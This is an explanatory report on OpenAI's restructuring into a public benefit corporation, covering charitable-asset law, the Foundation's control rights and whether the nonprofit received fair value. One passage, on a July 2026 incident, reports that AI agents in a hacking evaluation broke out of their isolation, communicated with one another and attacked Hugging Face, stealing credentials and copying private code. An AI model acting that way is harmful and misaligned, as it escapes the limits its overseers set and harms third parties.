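# OpenAI's restructuring as a precedent for charitable conversion law

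## OpenAI's charity and the rules for charitable assets

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. In 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary so that it could raise money from investors. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's board and owns 26% of the company. Scholars of nonprofit law, former employees and California charities objected that the change weakens the rules that keep charitable assets in charitable use. OpenAI replied that the charity had kept control, received fair terms and needed the change to raise money.

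A charity has no owners. Donors give to it and governments exempt it from tax on the understanding that its assets will permanently serve a public purpose. That promise is harder to keep when a charity owns a lot that investors want, as OpenAI's does. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

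The rules for charitable assets may be relaxed again, depending on the kind of precedent the deal sets. A binding precedent is a court ruling that later courts must follow, while a practical precedent is an example that boards, investors and regulators copy because it worked.

### The basic law

The rules start from the certificate of incorporation, which founders file with a state to create a corporation and set its purpose. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry includes the nonprofit's original certificate, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate established the nonprofit to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to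 another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

The present purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, takes the wording of the purpose from an amendment of 23 April 2020. A smaller difference is that the founders promised in 2015 to seek to open-source the technology "when applicable", while the later text, quoted by the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui, contains only a promise to seek to distribute it.

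Directors owe their duty to this purpose. The leading Delaware case is the state Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a quarrel among four siblings over a family foundation. Tax law was forcing the foundation to sell most of its stock in Alleghany, a company that one of the brothers chaired. The foundation swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares, at market prices. All four siblings sat on the foundation's board and held Alleghany stock themselves, so no neutral director had approved the deal, and Delaware's attorney general challenged it.

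The court upheld the swap. It held that a charity set up as a corporation is governed by corporate law, which is less strict than trust law. A trustee may almost never deal with himself, but a charity's directors may approve a deal in which they have an interest if independent directors or a court find it fair. If only a court can judge the deal's fairness, the directors must prove that both the price and their own dealing were fair. The court added that people who run a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's powers.

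Both sides of the OpenAI dispute can use *Oberly*. The special duty gives regulators a strong principle, and Hedley and colleagues rest much of their argument on it. But the court applied that duty fairly leniently. It refused to second-guess facially valid decisions by a charity's directors, and the directors won even though they had never hired an investment bank to advise the foundation on the price.

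The fair value requirement follows from the same duty and from the ban on private gain. A charity that sells an asset for less than it is worth in effect gives the buyer the difference.

A charitable trust legally binds assets to the charitable purpose for which they were given or are held. How strictly it binds a corporation is contested. In *Oberly* the judges described a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift, to be used for its corporate purposes, and OpenAI's lawyers have disputed in court that early donations by Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued, created an enforceable trust. There is less room to argue about whether existing charitable assets must stay charitable. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, write that they must, whatever the board decides, and that Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted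 to that charity's own purposes. Money held for the safe development of AGI is therefore committed to that purpose rather than to charity in general.

A charity that wants to use existing assets for a different purpose needs a court's approval, and the attorney general is a necessary party to the case. The court applies the doctrine of *cy pres*, which, in Chan Loui's summary, requires that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new one reasonably approximates it. These grounds do not include the prospect of attracting more money for a new purpose.

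The public cannot enforce these rules directly. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate or hold property in California, under the statute recited in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that relying on his office for enforcement left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law puts the burden on the attorney general, and added that an attorney general who fails to challenge a conflicted deal "would effectively ratify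 it" for the beneficiaries.

### Three events called conversion

People use the word "conversion" for three different things, which the law treats very differently.

Delaware law leaves a charity little room to change its own legal form. The Delaware Code's conversion section lets corporations become partnerships, limited liability companies and other entities, but it does not authorize a charity to convert if doing so would lose or impair its charitable status. The code's *Nonprofit nonstock corporations* section also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation.

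A charity may also sell its business and carry on with the proceeds. The familiar examples come from health care, where special statutes apply. Under the Delaware Code, a health charity planning such a deal must give the attorney general at least 180 days' notice, and the proceeds that count as public assets go into a new tax-exempt foundation. These rules don't cover AI laboratories. OpenAI's lawyers made the same point about California's equivalent rules in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), after California charities compared the company to the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit in the 1990s.

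Finally, a charity may reorganize a company it controls. The statutes require little for this. A limited liability company can become a Delaware corporation by filing two certificates, once it has whatever approval its governing documents require. OpenAI says its restructuring is of this kind. Its lawyers wrote that the deal was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind", since the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and keep control of the business.

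The lawyers were right that the restructuring was legally a reorganization, not a sale. But this settles less than they wanted, because a reorganization can also take control or money away from a charity, and the duty in *Oberly* covers any act that threatens the charity's purpose or assets. The label does affect procedure. A Delaware hospital sale requires a long notice period and the proceeds have a fixed destination, whereas two attorneys general had to negotiate with OpenAI for the safeguards they wanted.

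### The 2015 charity and the 2019 company

OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016 that it wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its assets then included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, one of its four founding directors and now its chief executive, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It had no shareholders, and its bylaws made the sitting directors its only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. It registered with California's charity regulator in August 2017, well over a year after it first received assets, although the registration form gives charities thirty days.

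Hedley and colleagues count $130.5 million in donations. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, gives $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Either figure was far less than the board came to think OpenAI needed. OpenAI (2019), in *OpenAI LP*, explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and on "attracting and retaining talented people". Its lawyers later gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018.

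The board responded with a capped-profit structure. Investors and employees could earn returns from a new company, OpenAI LP, up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial interest in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI told investors in the paperwork that the mission came first, even at the expense of their entire investment, and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

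This was also when charitable assets first moved into a company with private investors. OpenAI's lawyers say that the nonprofit received a capped stake equal to the assets' independently assessed fair market value, plus its claim on everything above the caps. That residual claim could have been worth little or an enormous amount. OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

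### How the plan changed

By 2024, investors wanted ordinary shares. A $6.6 billion funding round late that year would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring plans.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a valuation set by independent advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. It also argued that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who financed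 the mission.

The nonprofit would have become a rich grant-maker with no say over AGI. Chan Loui understood the company to be arguing that the nonprofit's activities would change but its purpose would not. She found that plausible for a charity with a general purpose but unconvincing for one whose main activity was overseeing how OpenAI develops AGI. She also did not think the company could easily show that the nonprofit's purpose had become impracticable. Trouble raising money might keep OpenAI from building AGI first, but the nonprofit's purpose never required that. Hedley and colleagues compared the nonprofit to a nuclear-safety charity that sells control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

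They also asked why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control at all. Giving up control turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. A $40 billion funding round in the spring of 2025 valued it at $300 billion, and by Chan Loui's account it might have had to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Yet on 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would stay in control and that ordinary stock would replace the profit caps.

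Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, attributed the reversal to civic leaders and to talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Jennings's office in Delaware credits its own "engagement and prompting", along with California's. Both had a motive for saying so, OpenAI to please its regulators and Jennings's office to show results, but their accounts agree and fit the dates. The December plan probably would not have changed so much without the two attorneys general.

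Settling the details took until autumn. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as its financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). California received formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and its agreement with OpenAI is dated 27 October. The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the deal had closed.

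OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the final arrangement, in which the for-profit company is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It holds 26% of the stock and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the price rises enough. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

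This arrangement raises three questions under charity law. The first, about purpose and control, is whether the Foundation can still direct OpenAI toward the mission in its certificate. The second, about price, is whether the Foundation received fair value for the claims it gave up in exchange for its shares. The third, about enforcement, is who can hold OpenAI to the rules if the attorneys general do not.

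## Whether the charity kept its purpose and its control

A charity can keep the wording of its purpose but give up the means of pursuing it. Critics of OpenAI's December 2024 plan thought the plan would abandon both. The October 2025 deal kept the wording, so the dispute is now mostly about how much control the Foundation still has.

### The case against the first plan

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, treated the December plan as a change of purpose in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), and asked whether a court could approve it on any of the grounds for *cy pres*. They argued that ensuring AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. Courts call a purpose wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs, and OpenAI was complaining that it had too little. That left impracticability, which courts rarely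 apply. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would persuade a judge, since winning the race to AGI was never the charity's purpose.

They thought the plan would probably fail at the next step too, because a new purpose has to be "as near as possible" to the old one. Grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good, but they have little to do with AGI.

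Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company on three conditions. The nonprofit would need fair market value for its assets, including payment for the loss of control, and enough liquid money to operate. More than half of its directors would need to be free of any economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would have to include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

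They wrote this in February 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control, so their argument does not directly apply to a deal in which the Foundation appoints the company's board. But if the Foundation does not control the company in practice, the deal is close to the plan they rejected, and their conditions become relevant again.

The open letter *Not for Private Gain* followed in April. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, and legal scholars such as Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard. They listed six safeguards that they thought the plan put at risk:

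- Profit came second to the charitable purpose.
- OpenAI's leaders had a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce.
- Investors' profits had a cap.
- OpenAI had committed itself to a board with an independent majority.
- AGI, once built, would belong to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, included a "stop-and-assist" promise: if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

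The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for losing control, because even a rich foundation could buy far less influence over AGI than the nonprofit already had by controlling a leading developer. They also pointed out that OpenAI was offering nothing for control, since the new shares would only replace the nonprofit's existing economic interest. The argument is strong when a charity's purpose is this specific, because money can replace control only if the charity can buy the same result with it.

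### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers responded on 15 May 2025 to a separate petition from California charities. OpenAI had by then dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, so the lawyers argued that there was no conversion to stop. They said the nonprofit and the new company would have the same mission. The nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission. The lawyers compared this arrangement to Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

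They also argued that the mission depended on the change. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because it could not offer them ordinary shares. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, companies with no charitable duty would control AGI.

The need for capital is a good reason to simplify the shares but a weaker reason to change what directors owe to the mission, which the new structure also did. OpenAI had told its earlier investors that the mission took precedence over profit. The directors of a PBC must balance the mission against other interests, as the lawyers acknowledged. The group behind the April letter, Not For Private Gain, argued in a follow-up letter the same month that the new directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate gave them one. The attorneys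 general later obtained such a duty, but only for safety and security.

### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from a special class of shares called Class N stock. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds these shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

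OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately hurts the Class N holder.

These rights protect the Foundation's position well but give it little say in how the company operates. They do not cover budgets, products, commercial contracts or the choice of chief executive, so the Foundation has to rely on the directors it appoints for those decisions.

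The Foundation has more power over safety and security. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the company's certificate requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding these matters, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also has a contractual right to approve what the company does in this area, and can halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement over what is reasonable.

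An ordinary shareholder with 26% would have far weaker powers than these. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) therefore calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, but "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control of the whole business.

Part of the downgrade is that the mission no longer comes first outside safety and security. OpenAI says the new company's "mission and commercial success advance together", but they may not always. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, could serve shareholders at the mission's expense, and the directors may now weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. It is also unclear what "safety and security" covers, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

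The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost everyone with the power to dismiss the company's directors was one of them. If their main loyalty is to the company, the Class N stock mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The October 2025 agreements require a second Foundation-only director within a year. They also require annual training for directors who sit on both boards, which the company's own compliance chief helps to provide. Training can remind directors of their duties to both organizations, but a director who has approved a decision for the company is still badly placed to judge it for the charity.

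The shareholders' power to remove directors matters less. Holders of two-thirds of the shares can remove a director without the Foundation's agreement, but shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's 27%, would have to support it. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The power would threaten the Foundation's control more if new share issues diluted its stake.

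The table shows what happened to the six safeguards in the April letter, drawing mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| Safeguard | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | For the Foundation's directors |
| Capped investor profits | Yes | No | No |
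| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not required | Yes, but the company's board decides who is independent |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but outside the company's certificate |

Losing the right to govern AGI was probably the nonprofit's largest loss of control. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize AGI. The Foundation now has no special right over AGI beyond its safety powers and its power to appoint directors.

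### The first year

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" just after the deal closed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging in a review of the first year. The testimony shows that the committee uses its power. But it is not public when or why the committee asked for the delays, so it is hard to tell whether it has ever stopped something the company badly wanted to do.

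The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

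There had been warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's power to halt a release was little use here because the damage happened during testing. But its authority also covers model development, so it could have stepped in if it had known.

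Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The evidence for noncompliance is thin, because although the decisions to carry on look careless, nothing public shows that directors put profit ahead of safety. The incident is better evidence that the committee may lack the capacity to oversee the company.

The committee's members are part-time. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation had no chief executive and had not yet named its second Foundation-only director, who was due by late October. The two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,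 which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is worrying because the agreements give the Foundation a large role in safety, and he is the person best placed to make sure it fulfills that role.

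### Whether formal control works

Some scholars doubt that the old structure protected the public much. Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues that such structures are worth having only if they change what a company does and their protection outweighs their drawbacks. He doubts both. Directors with formal control may give in to whoever supplies the company's money and computing power. Outsiders may care more about safety than insiders do but know less about the technology.

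Weiss also thinks profit caps are weak. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new technology, and a cap on financial returns does little to restrain them. A cap can even backfire, because owners with a limited upside have less reason to accept a lower value today for later gains, including gains from stricter safety standards. Unfamiliar terms may also drive away investors and staff.

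OpenAI's history supports his point about informal power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then had full formal control, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, Microsoft intervened, and he returned under a largely new board. The evidence that profit caps deter investors is more mixed. OpenAI raised billions of dollars with the caps in place, though later investors made their funding conditional on a new structure.

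If Weiss is right, rolling back such a structure need not harm the public. But he asks what policymakers should want from AI startups in general, and a charity's directors have a narrower duty. They can't give up control of a charitable asset just because they have exercised that control badly, and weak control may equally be a reason to strengthen it.

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) helps explain when nonprofit control works. Some nonprofits own a business for its income, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does with the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Outside investors want profit too, so the two sides mostly agree. Other nonprofits control a business to make it serve a social aim, which brings them into conflict with investors. The conflict is hardest to manage when, as at OpenAI, the business depends on those investors for capital and the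 aim is difficult to measure.

For such cases, Eldar and Ørberg want nonprofit boards to be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the business, and a public supervisor, like Britain's Charity Commission, to check that the business still serves its aim. The October 2025 agreements do only a small part of this. They require independent directors but let the company's board judge who qualifies. Eldar and Ørberg also note that the restructuring appears to move OpenAI from the social model toward the income model, in which the Foundation draws money from its shares and gives it away.

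### Whether the purpose changed without a hearing

The nonprofit's legal purpose did not change. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate unchanged, and Not For Private Gain knew of no change as of September 2026. Reports that OpenAI removed "safety" from its mission statement are therefore misleading if they refer to its legal purpose. In the certificate Bloomberg Law published before the restructuring, the main clause already gave only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Safety appears later, in a provision that allows the nonprofit to support efforts to distribute the technology safely.

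The December 2024 plan should have needed a *cy pres* hearing, because it would have left the nonprofit with no part in overseeing AGI. The October 2025 deal probably did not need one, because the Foundation kept some real means of pursuing its purpose, and *Oberly* gives a charity's directors a good deal of freedom to choose among means. The Foundation's grants are also easier to defend than Chan Loui and Horwitz's argument suggests. The certificate covers distributing the benefits of AI as well as the technology itself, and even Not For Private Gain considers the grant areas to be in line with the mission, including curing diseases and making society resilient to AI.

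In practice, though, the charity has lost part of its purpose. The nonprofit could once direct all of OpenAI's work toward the mission, and it would have governed AGI. The Foundation can now block unsafe decisions, appoint a board made up mostly of its own directors, and give money away. No court reviewed that change. In a *cy pres* case, OpenAI would have had to prove that the old purpose had failed, but here the attorneys general only had to decide whether to object.

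How much of the charity's purpose survives now depends largely on the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee had its own staff and more directors from outside the company, it could still do much of what the nonprofit was set up to do. Otherwise, the Foundation will be close to the grant-maker that OpenAI proposed in December 2024.

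## What the charity gave up and what it was paid

Judging whether the charity got fair value requires pricing both what it gave up and what it received, but the public has figures only for the latter.

Before October 2025 the nonprofit controlled the whole business, had the right to govern AGI and was entitled to all profit above the investors' caps. It also owned a direct stake of about 2%, according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain. In the recapitalization it gave up its claim to profit above the caps, the right to govern AGI and much of its control. It received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares.

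OpenAI has disclosed little about the warrant. The Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount depends on how far the price is above the target when the warrant expires. On that description, the Foundation would get nothing if the price passed the target in year eight but fell back below it by year 15. A tenfold rise would value OpenAI at roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

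### The claim above the caps

The claim above the caps is the hardest part to value, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much its investors could earn before reaching their caps. To see why the amount matters, suppose the investors' capped claims total $1 trillion, a figure invented for illustration. Leaving aside the warrant, the small direct stake and any dilution from later share issues, the nonprofit would get everything above $1 trillion under the old structure, but gets 26% of the whole under the new one.

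| Value of the company | Old claim above the caps | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

So the trade favors the charity if OpenAI does moderately well and costs it a great deal if OpenAI does extremely well. The charity breaks even if OpenAI is worth the capped total divided by 0.74, the share of the company that the Foundation doesn't own. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the break-even value would be about $680 billion, which is less than the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

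Nobody knew in 2025 how valuable OpenAI would become, so a fair price depended on the odds of each outcome. Suppose the only possible outcomes were valuations of $500 billion and $3 trillion. The charity's old claim would then be worth more on average than what it received in exchange if the chance of the higher valuation exceeded about 10%. Reasonable people could put that chance at 5% or at 20%, and so disagree about whether the charity gained or lost.

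The warrant makes up some of the difference, but only once the company is worth about $5 trillion. In the example, the charity is worse off from $1.35 trillion upward. At $5 trillion, the old claim would have paid $4 trillion, while the 26% stake pays $1.3 trillion. The warrant might then add "hundreds of billions of dollars", according to a report in The Information quoted in Obsolete's newsletter article *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, but the charity would still receive far less than under the old claim.

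The caps were meant for outcomes this large, which may never happen. Obsolete cites estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that imply OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI, and nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. Altman defended removing the caps by saying they made sense when one AGI developer might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If he is right, the extreme outcomes are less likely and the nonprofit gave up less. Obsolete argues that investors had little reason to fight caps they never expected to reach. This argument is good but not conclusive, since investors may also have disliked the caps for making the shares hard to value and sell.

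### Other prices

The 26% stake compares well with the first figure that became public. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit would get about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then reportedly seeking, or 19% at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion.

What the charity received looks less good beside Musk's February 2025 bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which equals between 29% and 62% of the company's value on the same two valuations. In their May 2025 response to the California charities, OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham by a competitor and said it would have "no relevance" even if genuine, because the nonprofit was not giving up control.

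The lawyers were right that Musk's price included control of OpenAI, which the Foundation has partly kept. As a rival, Musk also had reasons to bid that were unrelated to the value of the assets. But the nonprofit lost its direct authority over most of the business, and that authority was worth something. According to Obsolete, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the company. That seems too high for a charity that still appoints the board, but no one has published an estimate of what the lost control was worth.

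The latest figure is the $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report on the filing from 1 December 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total includes $26.8 billion of share rights, which are apparently the warrant. If so, this is the first public estimate of the warrant's value.

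The $167 billion is the value of what the charity now owns. It doesn't prove that the deal was fair, because the claim the charity surrendered would also have become more valuable as OpenAI grew. Leaked company accounts don't settle whether the deal was fair either. Quartz (2026) reported that they show a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability", but that figure combines the two.

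### Microsoft's share

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, could have blocked the restructuring but agreed to it in return for a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and new partnership terms. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

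This veto affected what the charity could get, because a larger stake for the Foundation would have had to come from Microsoft, the employees or the other investors, and Microsoft could refuse any split it disliked. The nonprofit controlled the company, so it could refuse too. But its board, unlike Microsoft, had divided loyalties, since Altman was a member and most of the directors were about to join the new company's board as well.

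Microsoft also gained from two of the charity's losses. It exchanged a capped return for ordinary shares that would be worth about $810 billion if the company were valued at $3 trillion. Its rights to OpenAI's technology also now extend to AGI. The Foundation's 26% stake may include some payment for these losses, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

### Who checked the price

The nonprofit's own board was the first check. OpenAI says the directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Under *Oberly*, approval by independent directors would make the price much harder to challenge in court. OpenAI counts every director except Altman as independent. Obsolete points out that three others, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. Even without Altman and those three, five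 of the nine directors remained, so OpenAI could still argue that an independent majority had approved the deal.

Delaware made the most serious outside check on the price. It hired the investment bank Moelis and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Delaware Department of Justice lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the three main aims of its review. Moelis worked for the state rather than for OpenAI, so its involvement is evidence that the price was at least defensible. But the department's announcement includes neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusions.

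California relied more on OpenAI's word. In his agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General promised not to object to the deal and said he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's representations, one of which was that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement also mentions his own advisers, and his office worked with Delaware's, so he may have known more than this wording suggests. His promise depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, which gives him some protection.

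Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement gives a figure for what the nonprofit gave up, and OpenAI has not released the terms of the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check the price. Not For Private Gain sensibly proposes testing whether the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the old claims under the financial projections that OpenAI showed its investors. OpenAI could run that test and publish the result.

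### The health-care conversions

California had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Regulators allowed this only after the insurers set aside their charitable assets for the public, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The money went to new foundations with separate boards.

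The largest case was Blue Cross of California. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. At first it offered nothing to charity, arguing that the nonprofit still existed and owned most of WellPoint. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, eventually insisted on a payment. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. The HealthCare Foundation gradually sold its WellPoint shares and passed most of the proceeds to the Endowment.

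Like OpenAI, Blue Cross at first put its business into a for-profit company, left a nonprofit on top and denied that it was converting. The two cases differ mainly in what happened to the charity afterward. The health foundations became independent of WellPoint and could diversify their investments, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with OpenAI's for-profit company and holds nearly all of its wealth in that company's stock.

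On 9 April 2025 a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned the state's attorney general for something close to the Blue Cross result. They asked him to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and give them to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, has raised the same concerns since.

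OpenAI's lawyers denied that this was a conversion. They also said that the nonprofit had not diverted any charitable assets, because its main assets were its interests in the for-profit company, which it still held for charitable purposes. This was a reasonable reply in May 2025, but it cannot show that the exchange was fair that October, when the nonprofit gave up those interests.

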